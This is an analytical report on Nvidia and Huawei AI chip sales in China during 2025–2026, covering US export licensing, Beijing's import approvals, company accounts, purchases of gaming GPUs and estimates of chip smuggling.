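A buyer needed China's permission as well as an American license. Before the January rule took effect, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). By the time Nvidia won US permission, Beijing had turned to promoting domestic chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from June.

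Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

If H200 exports were still minimal in mid-July, as that testimony indicates, they account for very little of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted for January to June. The rest must have been H20s, from distributors' stock or sold under the 2025 licenses, or gaming, workstation and smuggled chips, which IDC may have counted. The second half of 2025 has a similar gap, when IDC's figures imply almost a million Nvidia chips although the first H20 licenses arrived only in August and Chinese officials were telling companies not to use H20s.

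Beijing began letting in some H200s during the summer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported on August 21 that each company's US-licensed allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which still had to stay outside the mainland. The May records list 75,000 per seller for the largest buyers, so either the bureau later raised some allowances or the reported number is approximate.

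Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The two countries' rules help explain the choice of Hong Kong. The January US policy eases exports only to users in China or Macau, and the presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing can treat it as outside the mainland, so it is one of the very few places where a Chinese company could hold a licensed H200 without bringing it into the mainland market.

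According to Technopolis News, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Case-by-case import licenses suit that aim because officials can admit a few chips where domestic supply falls short and stop when it improves, without having to announce a ban.

### The industry ministry's September plan

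China's published plans are milder than the reported instructions. On September 7, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released its five-year plan for the information and communications industry, which runs to 2030. It calls for the orderly deployment of AI computing clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips, and for greater efforts to adapt them to domestic processors, according to 东方财富网. Adapting them means making software and systems run well on Chinese hardware, and the work this takes is a common reason for preferring Nvidia. The passages reported in the press set no quota for Chinese chips and don't ban foreign ones.

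The plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", according to *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. Chinese statistics of this kind usually count 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 990 trillion a second. On that basis, the target equals roughly 10 million H100s, including capacity already installed. The investment of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) is for information infrastructure in general, not only chips.

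The plan's emphasis on very large clusters may matter more to chipmakers than its wording about domestic processors. Telecom operators and local governments build many of China's data centers, and they follow plans like this one. If they also follow the unpublished guidance on state-funded projects, Nvidia can't supply a large part of those 10 million H100-equivalents, even if US export rules allow the sales.

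### The changes of November 2026

Nvidia ended its licensed sales itself. On November 17 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25, so by then Beijing's approvals had allowed much more than the "minimal" exports of July, at least as far as Hong Kong. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) confirms the halt.

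Two days later, a new US rule on remote use took effect. In guidance of May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that they still needed a license to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The November rule extends the controls to data centers that other companies own. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s or H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into several small ones.

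Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes users headquartered in the US. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal can be contested, so operators and officials may still dispute what the law was before November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

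The law firm does not list a withdrawal of the January policy among the changes. In early December 2026 Nvidia could apparently still apply for H200 licenses, but it had chosen not to ship.

The table below leaves out smuggled chips. Gaming cards under the 4,800 limit were legal to export without a license throughout.

| Half-year | Data-center chips Nvidia could lawfully sell in China | What Chinese buyers were allowed to import |
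|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | H20 without a license until April 9, then only with one | No known ban on permitted Nvidia chips |
| Second half of 2025 | H20 with a license, from August | Officials discouraged the H20 and, in September, the RTX Pro 6000D; state-funded data centers reportedly limited to domestic chips from November |
| First half of 2026 | H20 and, from January 15, H200 with a license | H200 only with Beijing's approval; very few arrived |
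| Second half of 2026, to early December | H20 and H200 with a license; Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 by November 17 | H200 case by case, with most of each buyer's allowance kept outside the mainland |

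## What Nvidia and Huawei say about their own sales in China

Nvidia reported almost no sales of its main data-center chips to China for the months when IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators there. Huawei, which IDC ranks second, thinks it is probably first. Neither company has published the number of AI chips it sold in China, so the only checks on IDC's count are Nvidia's revenue and a remark by Huawei's chairman.

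### The H20 and H200 in Nvidia's accounts

The H20 and the H200 both belong to Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips before Blackwell. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, reports $4.6 billion in Hopper data-center sales to China for the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025. The US imposed its license requirement on April 9, so nearly all of that came from about ten weeks of unrestricted sales.

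The requirement left Nvidia with H20s it couldn't deliver and supplies it had already promised to buy. It took a $4.5 billion charge against profit because it no longer expected to recover the cost. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, was 60.5% that quarter and 74.9% a year later.

Sales to China then almost stopped. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 27, 2025. On its August earnings call, Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had received licenses but that it had shipped nothing under them (*NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). It estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter then under way if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). Actual H20 sales were about $50 million because large orders never came, according to VectorShift's summary of the November call.

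The 2025 licenses therefore account for very little of the roughly one million Nvidia chips that IDC's figures imply for the second half of 2025, unless sales recovered sharply in November and December. They account for even less of the 2026 count. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-center products to China between January 26 and April 26, 2026. The US began licensing small amounts of H200s in February, but when Nvidia filed its report in May, it had earned nothing from those licenses and didn't know whether China would let any of the chips in.

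H200 deliveries to China had started by mid-July. Nvidia executives said they made up less than 1% of data-center revenue, according to 东方财富网. Data-center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 26, so these H200 sales brought in less than $890 million. If each chip cost at least $20,000, that is fewer than 45,000 chips, or under 7% of IDC's 678,000. Many probably arrived too late to be included in IDC's first-half figure, since a US official still described exports as minimal on July 14.

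Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the following quarter, entirely outside the period IDC covered. These sales made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia announced on November 17. At $20,000 or more per chip, they amounted to at most 120,000 chips, less than half of the 272,000 Nvidia chips that US officials had approved for named buyers by May.

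Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to its Chinese sales. In August Nvidia assumed no data-center computing revenue from China for the quarter in which it then sold that $2.4 billion. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the November forecast also leaves out such revenue. The interim chief executive's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence, because it describes what the company was doing at the time. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about China than Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive.

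### How Nvidia assigns revenue to China

Nvidia also reports its total revenue from China, including Hong Kong, which is far larger than its Hopper sales. The table uses the quarterly figures from Nvidia (2026) and the annual total from *Segment Information*, a note to the company's annual accounts. An asterisk marks a calculated figure.

| Period | Revenue from China, all products | Hopper data-center sales to China |
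|---|---|---|
| January 27 to April 27, 2025 | $9.66 billion | $4.6 billion |
| April 28 to July 27, 2025 | $3.99 billion | no H20 sales |
| July 28, 2025 to January 25, 2026 | $6.03 billion* | about $50 million of H20s by October 26; later sales not published |
| January 26 to April 26, 2026 | $4.55 billion | none |
| April 27 to July 26, 2026 | $7.88 billion | less than $0.89 billion* |

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January, so its half-years start and finish almost four weeks later than IDC's. The half that ended on July 26, 2026 covers 156 of the 181 days from January to June. It leaves out most of January and includes most of July, when the first H200s were arriving.

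The way Nvidia assigns revenue to countries causes a bigger difference. Since the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, it has assigned revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Direct customers include distributors, cloud companies, and makers of graphics cards and servers. Revenue therefore counts as Chinese when a Chinese computer maker buys Nvidia chips for laptops that it sells in Germany, but as Taiwanese when a Taiwanese company buys chips and builds them into a server for a customer in Shanghai.

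Nvidia originally assigned revenue by billing address and reported $5.5 billion from China for the quarter to April 27, 2025. Under the new rule, the figure for the same quarter is $9.66 billion.

Nvidia's revenue from China must also include some data-center sales. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, that revenue was $7.88 billion. Nvidia's "Edge Computing" category, which covers products for PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars, brought in $7.20 billion worldwide. Even if Chinese companies had bought everything in that category, at least $0.68 billion would have been data-center revenue. The real amount must be a good deal higher, because other countries buy gaming cards too. It could include H200s, networking equipment, other data-center cards, and chips that Chinese server makers installed in machines for customers abroad.

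The three available measures of Nvidia's business in China changed by very different amounts over the year:

- Total revenue from China fell 9% between the first halves of Nvidia's 2026 and 2027 financial years.
- IDC's count of Nvidia accelerators fell 44% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.
- Hopper sales to China fell by more than 80% between the same two financial half-years.

The revenue total and the Hopper figure don't contradict each other, because they cover different goods. But the revenue total isn't evidence that Nvidia's AI business in China held up, nor is the Hopper figure evidence that Nvidia had left the country.

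### What 678,000 chips would cost

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data-center chips, so the table below uses three reference prices: Nvidia's US launch price for the RTX 5090 gaming card, average server spending per accelerator in China from IDC's figures for early 2025, and a low price for a top data-center chip.

| Average price | Reference | Revenue from 678,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | RTX 5090 gaming card, rounded | $1.4 billion |
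| $8,400 | Server spending per accelerator in China | $5.7 billion |
| $20,000 | Low price for a top data-center chip | $13.6 billion |

Nvidia's Hopper sales to China were less than $890 million in the half-year to July 26, 2026. Divided among the 678,000 chips IDC counted, that is at most about $1,300 each, less than the price of the gaming card. Licensed H20s and H200s, which are Hopper chips, can therefore only be a small part of IDC's count.

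At $20,000 each, the chips would have cost $13.6 billion, more than the $12.4 billion Nvidia earned from Chinese customers for all its products. If IDC mostly counted top data-center chips, Nvidia must have recorded much of the revenue under other countries. That is arithmetically possible, because $13.6 billion is only 8% of its worldwide data-center revenue for the half-year. If IDC mostly counted cheap cards, the revenue fits easily within the Chinese total. Nvidia's accounts alone don't show which kind of chip IDC mostly counted.

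A similar gap existed before the H200 was an issue. Dividing the $4.6 billion of Hopper sales in early 2025 by the 1.21 million Nvidia chips that IDC's figures imply for the first half of 2025 gives $3,800 per chip. Nvidia's quarter excluded most of January, but adding those weeks at the same daily rate raises the average only to about $5,200. That is a very low price for an H20, so IDC was probably already counting many other kinds of chips.

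Nvidia's accounts are easier to reconcile with the fall in IDC's count than with the 678,000 chips that remained. IDC's figures show Nvidia's shipments falling by about 532,000 chips between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in early 2025, or perhaps $6.3 billion including the weeks of January that figure leaves out. Dividing those amounts by 532,000 gives $8,600 to $11,800 per chip, a believable price for a weakened chip when the best ones cost more than $20,000. The loss of the H20 could explain the whole decline, which would mean that shipments of Nvidia's other chips were roughly unchanged at nearly 700,000 per half-year.

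The second half of 2025 fits this pattern less well, because IDC's figures imply about 300,000 more Nvidia chips than the pattern predicts. Distributors and server makers may have been delivering H20s they had bought before April. That stock would probably explain little of the 2026 count, because few companies would have left AI chips in a warehouse for nine months or more during a shortage.

Cheaper cards are a better candidate, because the gaming and workstation GPUs that Chinese companies reportedly bought would not appear in the Hopper figures. Nvidia itself sells some graphics products to data centers. Its Graphics segment, which covers gaming and workstation GPUs, had revenue of $7.92 billion in the quarter to July 26, $0.72 billion more than all of Edge Computing. At least $0.72 billion of graphics revenue must therefore have come from products that Nvidia classes as "Data Center".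 It would be reasonable for IDC to count such cards as data-center accelerators too.

Smuggled chips could also explain part of the gap. Nvidia would have recorded the sale under its direct customer's country, and would not need to revise the record if someone later took the chips to China.

The research and brokerage firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall to around 8% in 2026 and that Huawei's would grow to about 50%, according to ABC News. That forecast is much closer to the Hopper figures. Bernstein may be leaving out cards or sales channels that IDC includes, which would explain much of the gap between 8% and 34%.

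### How far to trust Nvidia's figures

Nvidia's revenue figures are reliable for what they cover. Its chief executive and finance chief must certify each quarterly report, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. Nvidia would take a serious risk for very little gain if it falsely said it had shipped no Hopper chips to China. But the rules that make it report what it sold and to whom don't require it to trace every chip to the data center where it was installed.

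Nvidia also has reasons to emphasize how little it sells in China. Telling investors not to expect Chinese sales keeps them from being disappointed, and small sales support Huang's case for looser export controls. Larger sales through unofficial channels would raise questions about how well Nvidia checks its customers. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News, but the published remark includes no year or definition of the market. Comparing that 95% with IDC's 34% therefore gives only a rough idea of how far Nvidia's share has fallen.

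### Huawei's claim to first place

In mid-September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to calculate, but that on the data Huawei could count, Ascend "should already have overtaken Nvidia". The word translated here as "should" in 東方財富網's Chinese text can also mean "probably".

Xu gave no unit figures or time period. The remark came a month before Reuters reported IDC's count, in which Ascend was 106,000 chips behind Nvidia for the first half of the year.

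Both could be right. Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia over the summer, since its shipments were rising while Nvidia's were falling. It may also have left out Nvidia chips it couldn't count, such as smuggled ones or gaming cards, and Nvidia's lead is small enough that omitting them could put Ascend ahead. Xu's caution suggests that Huawei did include some chips beyond Nvidia's licensed sales. If Huawei had counted only the H200s delivered by July, Ascend would have been ahead by more than ten to one on IDC's figure for Ascend, and Xu would have had little reason to hedge.

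Huawei's accounts are little help in checking this. The company belongs to its employees and has no listed shares, so it doesn't have to report quarterly sales by product or explain sudden changes in its business to stock-market investors. Its annual report doesn't list Ascend revenue separately. Nvidia's accounts rule out some explanations of IDC's 678,000, but Huawei publishes nothing comparable that could confirm or limit the 572,000 for Ascend.

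Huawei gains from being seen as the market leader. Buyers worry less about software and support when a chip is widely used, and Chinese officials can restrict Nvidia more easily if they believe a domestic supplier can replace it. But publishing output figures would help US officials judge how well the controls on Huawei's suppliers are working, so Huawei has reason to claim the lead without giving numbers.

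He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, has been more guarded about the technology. Asked how it compared with rivals', she said Huawei had found "pretty good solutions" but that only time would tell who could move faster, ABC News reported. Xu's admission that Nvidia's share is hard to count is more persuasive than the claim that followed it, because Huawei had nothing to gain from the admission.

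## The report that Chinese companies bought a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs

Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies bought more than one million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* summarized the story on October 13, 2026, the same day Reuters reported IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators. If IDC counted many of these cards, that would help explain how Nvidia shipped so many chips to China while reporting almost no sales of its main data-center products there.

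The Financial Times also reported that Chinese production of AI chips was doubling in 2026 but still fell short of what the largest technology companies wanted. Shipments from vendors other than Nvidia grew similarly, by about 90% in a year, according to IDC.

### Why the cards can run AI models

A gaming card draws images for a home PC, and a workstation card does the same for engineers and film studios, usually with more memory. Both contain the matrix-multiplying units that AI models rely on, and both run CUDA. A company can move much of its H20 software to these cards with little change, but moving it to a Chinese chip usually takes more work.

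Three product lines come up most often in the Chinese trade. The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card, and the 5090 D is a slower version made for China. The RTX PRO 6000D is a professional card with 84 gigabytes of memory, also weakened for China. The RTX PRO 5500 appeared on Nvidia's website in September 2026. It uses the same chip as the 5090, with all 21,760 processing cores, but has much more memory, which runs slower, according to 凤凰网's *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026).

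The table compares two of these cards with Nvidia's data-center chips. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the limits in US export rules or from a chip's TPP, the measure of computing power used in those rules.

| | RTX 5090 D | RTX PRO 5500 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Type of memory | graphics memory | graphics memory | HBM | HBM |
| Memory speed, GB per second | 1,792 | 1,398 | about 4,000 | about 4,800 |
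| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | about 594* | below 600* | 296 | 1,979 |
| Speed of links to other chips, GB per second each way | about 64 | about 64 | 450 | 450 |

The 5090 D does arithmetic twice as fast as the H20, but its memory is less than half as fast. To write one token for one user with a model of 20 billion one-byte weights, the 5090 D needs about 11 milliseconds to read the weights, the H20 needs 5, and the H200 a little over 4. The 5090 D can still write about 90 tokens a second, much faster than people read.

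Memory size is a bigger problem. Each user's conversation takes up memory alongside the weights. After loading this model, the 5090 D has 12 gigabytes left for conversations and the H20 has 76, so the H20 can serve about six times as many users each time it reads the weights. The PRO 5500 has 64 gigabytes left, which helps explain why buyers want it even though its memory is slower than the 5090's. An operator can also split it into two independent parts with 42 gigabytes each and run two smaller jobs without one disturbing the other.

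Traders told the technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网) that demand for cards with large memories had risen sharply in 2026 (*喊出300万张订单，英伟达RTX PRO 5500为何遭到提前疯抢？*). The price of the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, the stronger card on which Nvidia based the 6000D, rose from 60,000–70,000 yuan at the start of the year to 180,000–190,000 yuan. There were also reports in September that workshops in Shenzhen had rebuilt 5090s with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times the original amount.

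### Where they fall short

These cards are poorly suited to large training runs. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips store the adjustments and other working numbers as well as the weights. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 1.6 trillion bytes, which would require 50 RTX 5090 Ds or 12 H200s before any training data is loaded.

Those 50 cards would also have to exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer. Moving 10 gigabytes from one card to another takes at least 156 milliseconds over PCIe, compared with 22 milliseconds over the H200's links. Adding more cards increases total computing power, but it also means more cards have to wait for data from each other.

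Chinese companies have worked around these limits before. The Financial Times earlier reported, in a story summarized by AI Business, that factories removed the chips from Nvidia gaming cards and put them on new circuit boards to use in makeshift clusters. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, called this "desperate" and compared it to making art with a kitchen knife. The newspaper also said the gaming chips were worse at the high-precision calculations used to train large models.

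The limits are less severe for small models. ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that they could link many PRO 5500s to pretrain small models, the first and longest stage of training. The Information reported this on December 2, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026). The cards used more electricity and cost more to run than data-center chips. The companies still plan to use the PRO 5500 mainly for inference, three people told Reuters.

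### Whether the cards comply with US rules

Only some of these cards can legally be exported to China without a license. The exemption for cards that Nvidia doesn't design or market for data centers applies only below a TPP of 4,800, so it covers the 5090 D but not the standard 5090. Chinese traders openly quote prices for "5090" cards. Unless they all mean the 5090 D, some of the million cards may have reached China in breach of US rules. The RTX PRO 6000 server edition is very probably over the limit too.

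The 6000D and the PRO 5500 seem to comply with the export rules in different ways. Traders told 雷峰网 that the PRO 5500 has about twice the computing power of the 6000D. If Nvidia set the PRO 5500's total processing performance (TPP) just under 4,800, the 6000D's would be just under 2,400, and its performance density would be just under 3.2 on a 750-square-millimeter chip. The 6000D's TPP and performance density would then both fall just inside the limits for data-center chips, as the H20's do, so it would not need the workstation exemption. This estimate relies on traders' rounded figures, but it fits Nvidia's habit of designing chips to fall just below a threshold.

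The PRO 5500 would need that exemption because its density would be about 6.3, and data-center chips with a density of 5.92 or more need a license for export to China. A data-center contractor told 雷峰网 that Nvidia had presented the card as a workstation product to make approval easier. But it draws up to 600 watts, and Nvidia offers it with air or liquid cooling and in a form that fits server racks. 凤凰网 concludes that it is suitable only for company machine rooms. US officials could decide that Nvidia designed it for data centers, and exporters would then need a license, as they do for the H200.

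Beijing has become more willing to let companies buy such cards. A year after the internet regulator's order against the 6000D, the industry ministry asked some companies how many PRO 5500s they planned to buy and how they would use them. It told some of them it intended to approve the purchases.

### How far to trust the trade's numbers

The figure of one million comes from unnamed insiders, and it is hard to judge without knowing which part of the market they could see. A server dealer knows that week's card prices and which models customers ask for. Others can check some of this on public shopping sites, where the price of the 5090 rose by more than 50% in a month to over 50,000 yuan (about $7,400). But no single dealer sees all of the country's purchases, so a national total has to come from Nvidia, a large distributor or a guess.

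The PRO 5500 shows how far such totals can vary. Between October and early December, anonymous sources gave these figures for the same card:

- ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, and all Chinese customers more than 6 million, according to the Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, and partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested.
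- Chinese orders had passed 3 million, and Nvidia would supply China with at most 500,000 a quarter, 雷峰网 reported.
- Chinese orders came to $70 billion, of which Nvidia could fill only 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.
- Orders had passed 10 million, and Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years, according to The Information's December report.

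At the $11,400 per card that Reuters reported, $70 billion buys about 6.1 million cards, and 1% of that is 61,000. A supply of 500,000 a quarter would be 2 million a year. The sources may have meant different periods, but the figures differ so much that any one of them is a weak basis for a forecast.

Orders are especially unreliable in a shortage, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs, and can place the same order with several dealers. Sellers also gain from talk of a buying rush. Shares of Tianyang Technology, which had moved into renting out computing power, rose 12.38% on the day news spread of its contract for 20,000 PRO 5500s.

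The Financial Times said the million cards were bought, so its figure is more useful than these order totals. Still, newspapers with several sources can get the scope of a story wrong. In September 2025 the Financial Times cited three people for its report on Beijing's instructions to technology companies, then removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips, according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The removal changed the reported instructions from a general ban to an order about a single card.

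### Whether the cards could be in IDC's count

IDC's figure of 678,000 cannot include the RTX PRO 5500. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Any gaming and workstation cards in IDC's figure must be other models.

If companies bought one million cards at an even pace over a year, they bought about 500,000 in six months, or 74% of IDC's total of 678,000. But the pace may have picked up after June. The price of the 6000D rose from about 50,000 yuan in the middle of 2026 to more than 70,000 in August. If only a third of the purchases fell in the first half, they would equal about half of IDC's total.

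IDC's figures imply about 1.67 million Nvidia accelerators from July 2025 to June 2026. Even if the Financial Times's figure covers exactly those months and IDC counted every card, one million cards would be 60% of that total. That leaves about 670,000 chips unexplained, unless "more than 1 million" means far more than a million. Some of them may be gaming or workstation cards bought outside the technology industry, and others could be leftover H20s or smuggled data-center chips.

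Some H20s were probably still on the market, since a survey reported by Fortune (2026) in July found that they were becoming harder to find. The 6000D alone is unlikely to account for several hundred thousand chips. Before the regulator stepped in, several companies had planned to order only tens of thousands, and Stan describes Chinese interest in the card in 2025 as weak because buyers hoped for something better. If cards make up a large part of IDC's total, many of them must be gaming cards.

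IDC may decide whether to count a gaming card as a data-center accelerator based on who put it into the server. Some Chinese server makers sell machines with modified 5090s, or build cases large enough for the original ones. One dealer told 雷峰网 that Nvidia's formal partners have found it hard to offer such machines under its terms, which left the business to other server makers. An analyst who counts what server makers deliver would probably include these cards, but could more easily miss boxed cards that a cloud company bought and installed itself. IDC's worldwide server tracker deliberately excludes those self-installed cards.

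The price of the H20 gives a rough estimate of how many other Nvidia products IDC was already counting in early 2025. TechNode (2025) wrote that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $12 billion worth of H20s and reportedly secured one million of them, although it was unclear how many had arrived before the April restrictions. That works out at $12,000 each. At this price, the $4.6 billion to $6.3 billion of H20s that Nvidia probably sold to China in early 2025 would be 380,000 to 525,000 chips. IDC's figures imply 1.21 million Nvidia chips for that half-year, so roughly 700,000 to 800,000 were other products. Cheap cards would fit the low average spending per accelerator that IDC reported at the time, but Nvidia's sales figures don't rule out that some were smuggled chips.

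### Three possible mixes

IDC published no breakdown of its 678,000 figure, so the columns below only illustrate how it might divide. The last two rows exclude the gaming and workstation cards from both Nvidia's total and the market total.

| | Mostly cards | Cards and smuggled chips | Few cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming and workstation cards | 560,000 | 340,000 | 120,000 |
| H20s and licensed H200s | 70,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
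| Smuggled data-center chips | 48,000 | 268,000 | 458,000 |
| Nvidia's share without the cards | 8% | 20% | 30% |
| Huawei's share without the cards | 40% | 34% | 30% |

The first mix works only if IDC counted nearly all the cards, including those that customers installed themselves, and if companies bought slightly more than the 500,000 that an even pace would give for six months. It leaves Nvidia with 8% of the market, matching Bernstein's forecast for 2026. It also fits Jensen Huang's statement that US restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's data-center AI chip market to effectively nothing, if he was leaving out gaming and workstation cards.

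The second mix is possible only if IDC counted about two-thirds of the cards bought at that pace. This is easier to believe, because some cards would have gone into servers from established makers and others into machines that analysts rarely see. But the second mix also requires more than a quarter of a million smuggled chips in six months.

The third mix is the least plausible. At $20,000 each, 458,000 smuggled chips would have cost more than $9 billion in half a year. IDC's analysts would also have had to find most of those chips while missing or rejecting most of the gaming cards, which are easier to trace. The actual mix is more likely to be between the first two, in which Huawei sold many more data-center chips in China than Nvidia did, but gaming and workstation cards kept Nvidia in first place.

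## Restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China or used abroad

Smuggled chips could make up between 7% and about two-thirds of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in IDC's count, depending on how many gaming and workstation cards IDC included. The most detailed public estimate points to the lower half of that range. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

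By then, prosecutors and journalists had alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI says this equals about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, so those two sources had supplied about 1.2 million. Based on that total, smuggled chips would provide about 35% of China's AI computing power at the median estimate, 20% at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end.

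Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of the number of smuggled chips. One starts from chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain, and the other from the market for restricted chips inside China. Both should give roughly the same total, because nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages.

### From alleged cases to a national total

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, is a US indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of the chips reached China, but other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

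The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that they went to China, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero.

Epoch AI then assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends heavily on this scaling. In a simplified version of the calculation, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed gap and all the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and 80% of that is about 150,000 before the scaling.

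| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this route, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone produces almost the same spread. Epoch AI's median estimate of that rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although the upper end is 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise the low end of the simplified version to about 250,000.

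No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on the rates it gives for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it doesn't narrow the range much. If all 50,000 chips missing in the Megaspeed case turned up outside China, the middle figure in the table would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000.

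### Counting sellers inside China

Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the US restricts, so some sellers advertise openly and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI estimates total sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells.

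For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low numbers gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The plausible range is narrower because large and small sellers partly balance out, but a few very large sellers can still dominate the total. The Financial Times reported that one seller accounted for almost $400 million of the more than $1 billion worth of chips sold between April and July 2025, when the US was blocking the H20.

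Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers of this kind, and it adds the rest to its total. It estimates that about 700,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the routes by averaging random draws from both models, giving more weight to the alleged cases. The resulting range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Its low end is 290,000, higher than the low end of either route. This narrowing is reasonable when errors in one estimate tend to offset errors in the other, but here they may not, because some of the same cases appear on both lists and both routes rely heavily on the same newspapers' reporting. A range of about 200,000 to 2 million would be more cautious.

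### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

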